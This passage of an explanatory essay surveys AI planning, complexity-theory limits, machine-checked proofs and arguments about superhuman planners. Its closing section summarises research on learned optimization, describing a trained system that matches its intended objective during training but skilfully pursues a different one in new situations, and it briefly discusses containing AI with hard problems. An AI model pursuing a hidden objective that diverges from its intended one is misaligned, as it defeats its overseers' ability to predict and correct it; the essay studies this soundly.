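Writing the heuristics cost about $7 for all the models together. DeepSeek R1's heuristics cost 77 cents for each kind of problem, or less than a cent per test task, because the same heuristic works for every task of that kind. Most of R1's advantage over FF's heuristic came from problems about stacking blocks, picking up spanners, and making deliveries. R1 did worse on problems about painting floor tiles, where it solved four of the 90 tasks and FF's heuristic solved ten.

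Newer models can also plan by themselves. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), the same three researchers gave models 360 new tasks of the same eight kinds and checked every plan with a separate program. They then repeated the test with every meaningful name, such as "truck" or "load", replaced by a random string, a change that makes no difference to an ordinary planner.

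| Planner or model | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (a widely used planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Every model that had solved any tasks did worse with the random names, so the models' success depends partly on associations with words such as "truck" and "parcel". Gemini's results fell the least. Its written reasoning often identified a familiar puzzle from its structure alone, for example from the way boxes were pushed around a grid. But it never identified four of the eight kinds of puzzle, and it still solved 134 tasks of those kinds, compared with 141 before, so remembered solutions can't explain most of its success.

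Gemini's lead over the best planner is small overall, and the results vary widely by type of task. Gemini solved all 45 tasks about picking up spanners, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 36 of the 45 lift problems. All three ordinary planners solved all 45 lift problems, as we might expect, since finding some plan for a simple lift takes only polynomial time. The ordinary planners also needed just one processor core and at most half an hour per task, and often finished in seconds, while the models used far more computing power and energy. The tasks accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues note that ordinary planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one.

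### How much of the difficulty is the length of the answer?

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles of increasing size. The models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few discs but almost never with ten. When the puzzles became too hard, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even giving them the solution method did not help much. Many readers took this as evidence that such models can't really reason.

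Alex Lawsen replied that the test confused reasoning with writing out a long answer. The models had to list every move, and fifteen discs take 32,767 moves. If one move takes about ten *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models write, the list needs about 330,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could handle fifteen discs. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution.

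Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, but his explanation doesn't account for the whole failure. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked models for only a few moves at a time, and the models still went wrong at around eight discs. The same models solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers left out the impossible ones.

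Small errors can explain much of this. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of getting 1,023 moves right in a row. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed how to keep errors from building up. They gave a model the method and asked it for one move at a time, repeating each question until one answer had come up sufficiently more often than any other. They completed a tower of twenty discs this way, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

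Writing out a long answer is therefore difficult in itself, even when finding it doesn't require a hard search, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Newer models also make fewer mistakes. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps.

### How a learned guide finds proofs

A proof is easier to check than to find, so a program can afford to guess as long as something reliable rejects its mistakes. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in the journal *Nature* in November 2025, uses the proof checker Lean for this. It works much like AlphaZero:

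1. Lean shows what remains to be proved.
2. A network suggests possible next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof will need.
3. Lean carries out a suggested step if it is valid and shows what remains afterwards. If the step is invalid, Lean rejects it.
4. The search continues from the most promising results until nothing remains to be proved.
5. Training adjusts the network to make the successful steps more likely next time.

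A step may split a proof into several cases, and the program has to prove them all, just as a chess player needs an answer to every reply the opponent could make.

Lean can't read ordinary mathematical writing, so AlphaProof needed practice problems in Lean's language. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that DeepMind converted about 80 million statements into that language. When a problem is too hard, AlphaProof generates a huge number of variations on it and trains on those first, so some of its training happens while it is working on the problem.

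AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored as well as a silver medallist. AlphaProof's three included the hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. But people had translated the problems by hand into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours for all six.

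A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six new problems, working in ordinary language. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told Dong-A Ilbo that it could work faster than AlphaProof because it can cite known theorems as a mathematician would, whereas AlphaProof first has to prove any theorem that is not already in Lean's library.

### Which machine-found proofs can we rely on?

In 2026 machines moved from contest problems to open questions. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. It used known methods, and mathematicians tidied up the argument. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If so, that belief was a heuristic that kept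 them looking for a proof instead of a counterexample.

The most famous result since then is also the most thoroughly checked. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running it through several independent checkers.

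Such a certificate could mislead us in three ways. The checker could have a bug, though several checkers written in different programming languages are unlikely to share one. The proof could also rely on an extra assumption, or prove a different statement from the one people care about. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the statement matches the library's existing definition of the hypothesis. On 22 November, some repeat checks were still running, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved.

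At only thirty characters each, seventeen million lines contain about 500 million symbols, five times the limit in our example of Gödel's question about short proofs. Gödel saw no point in pursuing a conjecture without a proof below such a limit. But now that a machine has checked a longer proof, mathematicians want to know why it works and whether a shorter one exists. Alpöge himself says he has not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians are also reading a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

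Other results are less settled. On 8 September, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that it presented as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen then found that the paper and the Lean proof do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but it doesn't verify the argument in the paper.

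On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a test that gave a model about 4,000 problems. Many include Lean proofs, but about half of the results were published without being fully verified, according to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, the company withdrew three papers because of an error with a plus or minus sign and corrected fourteen others. It has also announced a 1,147-page proof that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics is mathematically sound, but it has not released the proof, so only a small committee can check it.

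The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis bears directly on how hard deduction is. OpenAI and Anthropic announced separate refutations on the same day. By November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treated the hypothesis as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still described the refutations as claims.

Brunner and colleagues show that the damage to complexity theory is small. The new methods reduce the exponent from n to a function that grows only slightly more slowly. This is compatible with an older, weaker conjecture from 1990. If that conjecture is true, many of the lower bounds derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold with almost the same exponents.

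The new methods also don't make satisfiability problems easier in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type would not beat the best earlier method on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ protons, so a problem that large could not be written down.

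## What would planning better than any human require?

A machine could plan better than any human without ever finding a perfect plan, as long as its plans were better than ours. Some writers argue that the hardness theorems leave little room even for this. In its strongest form, their argument goes like this:

1. Many of the problems that matter most to an intelligent agent, such as scheduling, designing molecules and planning against opponents, are intractable in the worst case.
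2. On such problems, even an enormous increase in computing power lets an agent solve only slightly larger instances.
3. Slightly better solutions bring only slight advantages.
4. So a machine with far more computing power than a person would achieve only slightly more.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, gives a longer version of this argument and disputes nearly every step of it.

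### Are the important problems really hard?

Hard problems are common. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives packing a suitcase and seating wedding guests as examples. Thirty items allow about a billion possible selections, and finding the most useful one that fits the weight limit is NP-hard. People settle for a selection that is good enough, perhaps by leaving out a pair of shoes, and a machine that packed slightly better than they do would already be superhuman at packing.

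Scott Aaronson makes the same point about intelligence in general. If P differs from NP, that limits people as much as machines. To outdo us, machines would only need heuristics less imperfect than the ones we got from evolution. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the theorems alone that machines can't be much better than people, but it doesn't show that much better heuristics exist or that anybody can find them.

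Good heuristics clearly do exist for some hard problems. In support of the complexity argument, the writer Ramez Naam pointed out that simulating molecules was still hard, even though computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s. But in 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements do. It had learned from known proteins how the sequence of a protein's building blocks relates to its shape, so it didn't need to simulate the physics of folding. The exact problem is as hard as ever, but biologists mostly wanted to know the shapes of proteins that occur in nature.

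Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need never fear running out of things to do. The theorems he had in mind apply to human mathematicians too. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* reports eight runs of an agent on a conjecture about distances that an OpenAI model had recently disproved. The agent could not search the web, and its model was older than OpenAI's announcement. All eight runs produced a correct or essentially correct disproof. The researchers chose the conjecture after a machine had already disproved it, so the result doesn't show how often such an agent would succeed on other open problems. But if machines can solve problems like this one, it is hard to see how the limits Myhrvold described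 could protect mathematicians' jobs.

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that hard problems limit every intelligence, however clever, just as they limit people. He recommends that anyone who wants to contain AI build the obstacles from hard problems, as cryptographers do to protect messages. He is stating a position and doesn't claim to have worked out how to do this.

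Cryptography is unusual, though, because cryptographers choose problems that are hard in almost every instance for anybody without the key. This is a much stronger condition than being hard in the worst case, and problems involving deliveries or proteins were not chosen to meet it. An attacker can also often avoid the hard problem. Branwen lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without breaking any ciphers, such as tapping cables, stealing keys and tampering with computers in the post.

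Adams is right that no machine will carry out a plan that depends on breaking a good cipher. For this to matter, he would have to show that the plans people hope for or fear depend on problems that hard. *10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that even a superintelligent machine probably couldn't break some ciphers, but doubts that this would limit it much in practice. Its evidence is that people managed to design engines and computer chips, which might have seemed to need an impossible amount of trial and error. That is weak evidence about technologies nobody has built yet, so neither side has settled the question.

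### How much further ahead can a faster machine look?

The second premise is nearly right for a machine that searches exhaustively. With b options at each step, looking d steps ahead takes about bᵈ evaluations, so

**depth = log(number of evaluations) / log(branching factor)**

The table compares a machine that can examine a billion positions with one that is a million times as fast.

| Options considered at each step | Depth with 10⁹ positions | Depth with 10¹⁵ positions | Steps gained |
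|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 29.9 | 49.8 | 19.9 |

A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves. If a planning program considers all of them at each step, a millionfold increase in speed lets it look only about four steps further. If it has a heuristic that narrows the choice to two moves at each step, the same increase adds about twenty steps.

A better heuristic can let a machine plan further ahead than a millionfold increase in speed would. The slower machine looks 10.0 steps ahead if it considers only eight of the 35 possible moves at each step, while the faster one looks 9.7 steps ahead if it considers all 35. If the slower machine considers only two moves at each step, it looks about thirty steps ahead. A machine that considered every move would need to examine about 10⁴⁶ positions to look that far.

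This assumes that the heuristic keeps the right move. If the shortlist includes a good move 99% of the time, the chance that it does so at every step is 90% for a ten-step plan and 74% for a thirty-step plan. A narrow search is therefore limited by the judgement that guides it, which is why KataGo could search ten million positions per move and still lose its ring of stones.

Against the second premise, Branwen also argues that complexity theory ignores constant factors, and that better hardware and code can make machines many orders of magnitude faster. Such gains help a lot when the method takes polynomial time, but if the time grows like 2ⁿ, a machine a million times as fast can handle only twenty more units of input. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* makes a similar point about language models that are given more time to think. Their results keep improving as the computing is repeatedly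 multiplied by a fixed factor, but a user can double the computing only so many times. Replying to comments, the essay's author mostly agreed with Branwen and called complexity a "soft limit".

### Do slightly better plans bring only slight advantages?

A small advantage can add up over many rounds. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning the majority of 101 rounds, and over a 99.9% chance of winning the majority of 1,001. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives an example from chess ratings. By the usual formula, the best program of 2016 should have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we ignore draws, that gives it a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

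Small savings can also matter a lot when margins are thin. If a delivery company earns £100 million and spends £97 million, its profit is £3 million. Better routes that cut its costs by 2% would save £1.94 million and raise its profit by about 65%. Its rivals would then have to find similar savings or lose business.

But not every task rewards better planning. Any sensible adult can force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a superhuman player has no advantage. Many practical tasks also limit how much better planning can help. Once the courier's route is within 1% of the shortest, no planner can shorten it by more than 1%. The third premise is therefore false as a general rule but true of some tasks, and we have to check each task to see how much room for improvement people have left.

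Naam also applied the complexity argument to AI systems that design their successors. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen objects that the AI could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

The answer also depends on how we set up the calculation. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and that a team of intelligence 1 does four units in a year, enough to build an AI of intelligence 2. If that AI is twice as good at the job, it does eight units in a year and builds an AI of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. The next AI has intelligence 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. If the AIs also had twice as much computing power as the team, the series would level off at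 8.

Nobody knows how the difficulty actually grows, and a single number may not be a meaningful measure of intelligence. But the calculation shows that we can't infer from diminishing returns alone whether progress would level off near the human level or far above it.

### What would replace simulating every future?

Machines play chess and Go better than any human, so a problem can be hard in theory and still allow superhuman play. But this doesn't show that machines can plan as well outside games. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* points out that Go, chess and the computer game StarCraft are all easy to simulate, and that a program plays in the same world it was trained in. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn chess. A courier who tried one delivery route a day would need about 120,000 years to make as many attempts. He could practise faster in a simulated city, but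 he could learn from it only what its designers had put in.

Outside games, a superhuman planner would first need **value estimates that hold in new situations**. A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one that it has overestimated. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good, and the random errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £10. The highest estimate will be about £32 too high on average. With a million plans, it will be about £49 too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The usual remedy is to give less weight to more uncertain estimates, but then the planner has to know how uncertain its estimates are in situations unlike any it has met.

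It would also need to **notice when a stored plan is out of date**. When roadworks became common, the courier's stored Tuesday round lost him two minutes a week on average. Suppose he can always find out whether the round is stale by checking the traffic news for two minutes. He then avoids the delays, which averaged ten minutes a week, and gains six minutes a week instead of losing two. A planner with millions of stored results would need checks like this that take very little time, and would have to know which assumptions behind each result are likely to change.

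**Quick, reliable ways to check proposals** would let the planner try many guesses. Suppose one in a thousand of its ideas is good. If it always recognises a good idea, it has a better than 99% chance of finding one within 5,000 guesses. But if its test also passes 1% of the bad ideas, it accepts about ten bad ideas for every good one. A proof checker such as Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof. Nobody has a comparably reliable test for a plan to reform a school or launch a product. Even in an exact model, a strategy against an opponent can be hard to check because the opponent has so many possible replies.

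Where it can't simulate the world accurately, the planner would have to do experiments. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that this would keep progress slow, because experiments take time and machines can't speed them up. But a good planner could do fewer of them. If there are about a million possible explanations of some disease in wheat, and each experiment rules out half of those that remain, twenty experiments are enough. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about half a million experiments on average.

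If each experiment takes a growing season, twenty in a row still take twenty years. The planner could run all twenty in the same year if it could design each one without the results of the others. But some experiments can't be designed until earlier results are in, and no planner can make wheat grow much faster. So intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but the slowest steps still set a minimum time.

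Finally, a planner can **make the world easier to predict**. Anyone with a thermostat can predict their living room's temperature at noon a month from now to within a degree, though nobody can do this for the temperature outside. Branwen mentions warehouses with barcodes on the floor so that robots can always determine their location. He also cites a remark attributed to John von Neumann that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

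Chaos can help with control, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to keep a chaotic system close to a regular motion by making repeated tiny adjustments. But this requires frequent measurements and a good idea of what each push will do, and nobody has managed it with the weather. Other people are also harder to control than a warehouse floor. The courier can make his day more predictable by agreeing delivery times with his customers, but they may want something in return. A planner that made people predictable by restricting what they could do would gain accuracy by making them worse off.

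### Is human-like skill too hard to learn from data?

Today's AI systems get most of their heuristics from training on data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that this can't work for human-like skills. If they are right, better hardware won't help much.

In a thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia has perfect data on how people behave. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program that fits in her computer's memory and behaves like a person.

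The standard she has to meet is very low. Suppose there are a hundred possible behaviours, and in each situation a person might show any of three. A program that chose at random would be right 3% of the time. Her program only has to beat that by some margin, which may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial. Her method doesn't have to produce such a program every time she runs it, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial.

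The proof that her task is intractable is a reduction from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had proved hard in 2022. We get examples of strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin flip. We have to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, we could solve this problem as follows:

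1. Give her method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin flip, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

So her method can't be fast unless Hirahara's problem is easy, which most theorists don't believe. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will differ from people in an enormous number of situations, even if it seems human. They call such systems "decoys".

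Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof begins with data about human behaviour, but its reduction needs a method that also works on Hirahara's strings, which have nothing to do with people. Dr Ingenia could have a method that learns human behaviour well and fails completely on those strings. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce.

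Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with "image recognition". The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that machines can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though they have done so since 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones. The mistake is like arguing that a particular timetabling problem must be hard to solve because satisfiability is NP-complete.

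One possible repair to the proof relies on the fact that people can follow almost any instructions with pen and paper, including instructions for scrambling a message so that nobody can work out how it was done. Examples of people doing this might be impossible to learn from. Guerzhoy answers that the data might include the steps people wrote down or the instructions they followed, which could make the task much easier. Leaving those out on purpose would make learning impossible, but in a way that is of little interest.

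Nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have. *10 quick takes about AGI* suggests that the algorithms behind human reasoning can't be too hard to find because evolution found them. That is a fair reply to the claim that no feasible process could produce such a mind, but it tells us little about whether Dr Ingenia's method would work, because evolution had billions of years and didn't work from a list of examples of human behaviour.

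The theorem also matters less for planning than it seems to, because a superhuman planner doesn't have to behave like a person. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, but it needed a quick way to find out whether it had won. For many real tasks, then, the lack of a good test of success may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of human examples.

### Does training produce habits or planners?

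A trained system might store many rules about what to do, or a method for working out what to do. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined when training would lead to each. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on some objective represented inside it. A system of rules can behave in much the same way without searching.

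Their argument resembles the break-even condition for stored plans. Suppose training can put a total effort of P into a system that has to deal with N different kinds of situation. It spends x of this effort on a general ability to search, which helps in every situation, and divides the rest among special rules for each kind. Then

**skill in each kind of situation = f(x) + (P − x) / N**

where f(x) is how much the search helps. To see how this works, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is the square root of x. With ten kinds of situation, it is best to spend only 25 units on search. With a hundred kinds, it is best to spend 2,500, and with two hundred or more, it is best to spend everything. The more varied the situations, the more worthwhile it is to learn a general method.

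Training that favours simple programs makes internal search more likely, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. Rules are more likely if training favours fast programs, since searching takes time whenever the system has to act. Engineers can make internal search less necessary by building a search into the system themselves, as AlphaZero's designers did.

If a system runs on stored rules, we can expect it to do what worked in similar situations during training, and to fail clumsily when nothing similar has come up. If it searches, its past actions are a poorer guide, because it may do something it has never done before if that scores well on its objective. We need to know that objective to predict what it will do. Hubinger and colleagues were most worried about a system that has learned to search for the wrong thing. Its objective might lead to the same actions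 as the intended one throughout training. In a new situation where the two objectives favour different actions, the system could pursue the wrong one just as skilfully.

Later evidence supports both parts of their account. The Sokoban network had learned something close to search from training alone. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models did arithmetic with a large collection of small rules, such as one that applies when the answer lies in a certain range. No single rule gave the right answer, but enough of them together usually did.

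In another experiment from 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi journeys in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced it to take a detour at about 1% of the turns, its success rate fell to around two-thirds. A network trained on random journeys, which cover more unusual situations, coped much better. This is roughly what we would expect from Hubinger and colleagues' argument, though the second network may simply have learned better rules.

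It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone what a system has learned. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where it ran and jumped past obstacles to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. So it hadn't learned to look for coins. It might have learned a rule such as "keep going right and jump over things", or it might have been searching for a way to reach the end wall. To find out, researchers could block the usual path and leave open a route that first leads left. An agent with the rule would keep running into the barrier, while one that was searching should find the way round.
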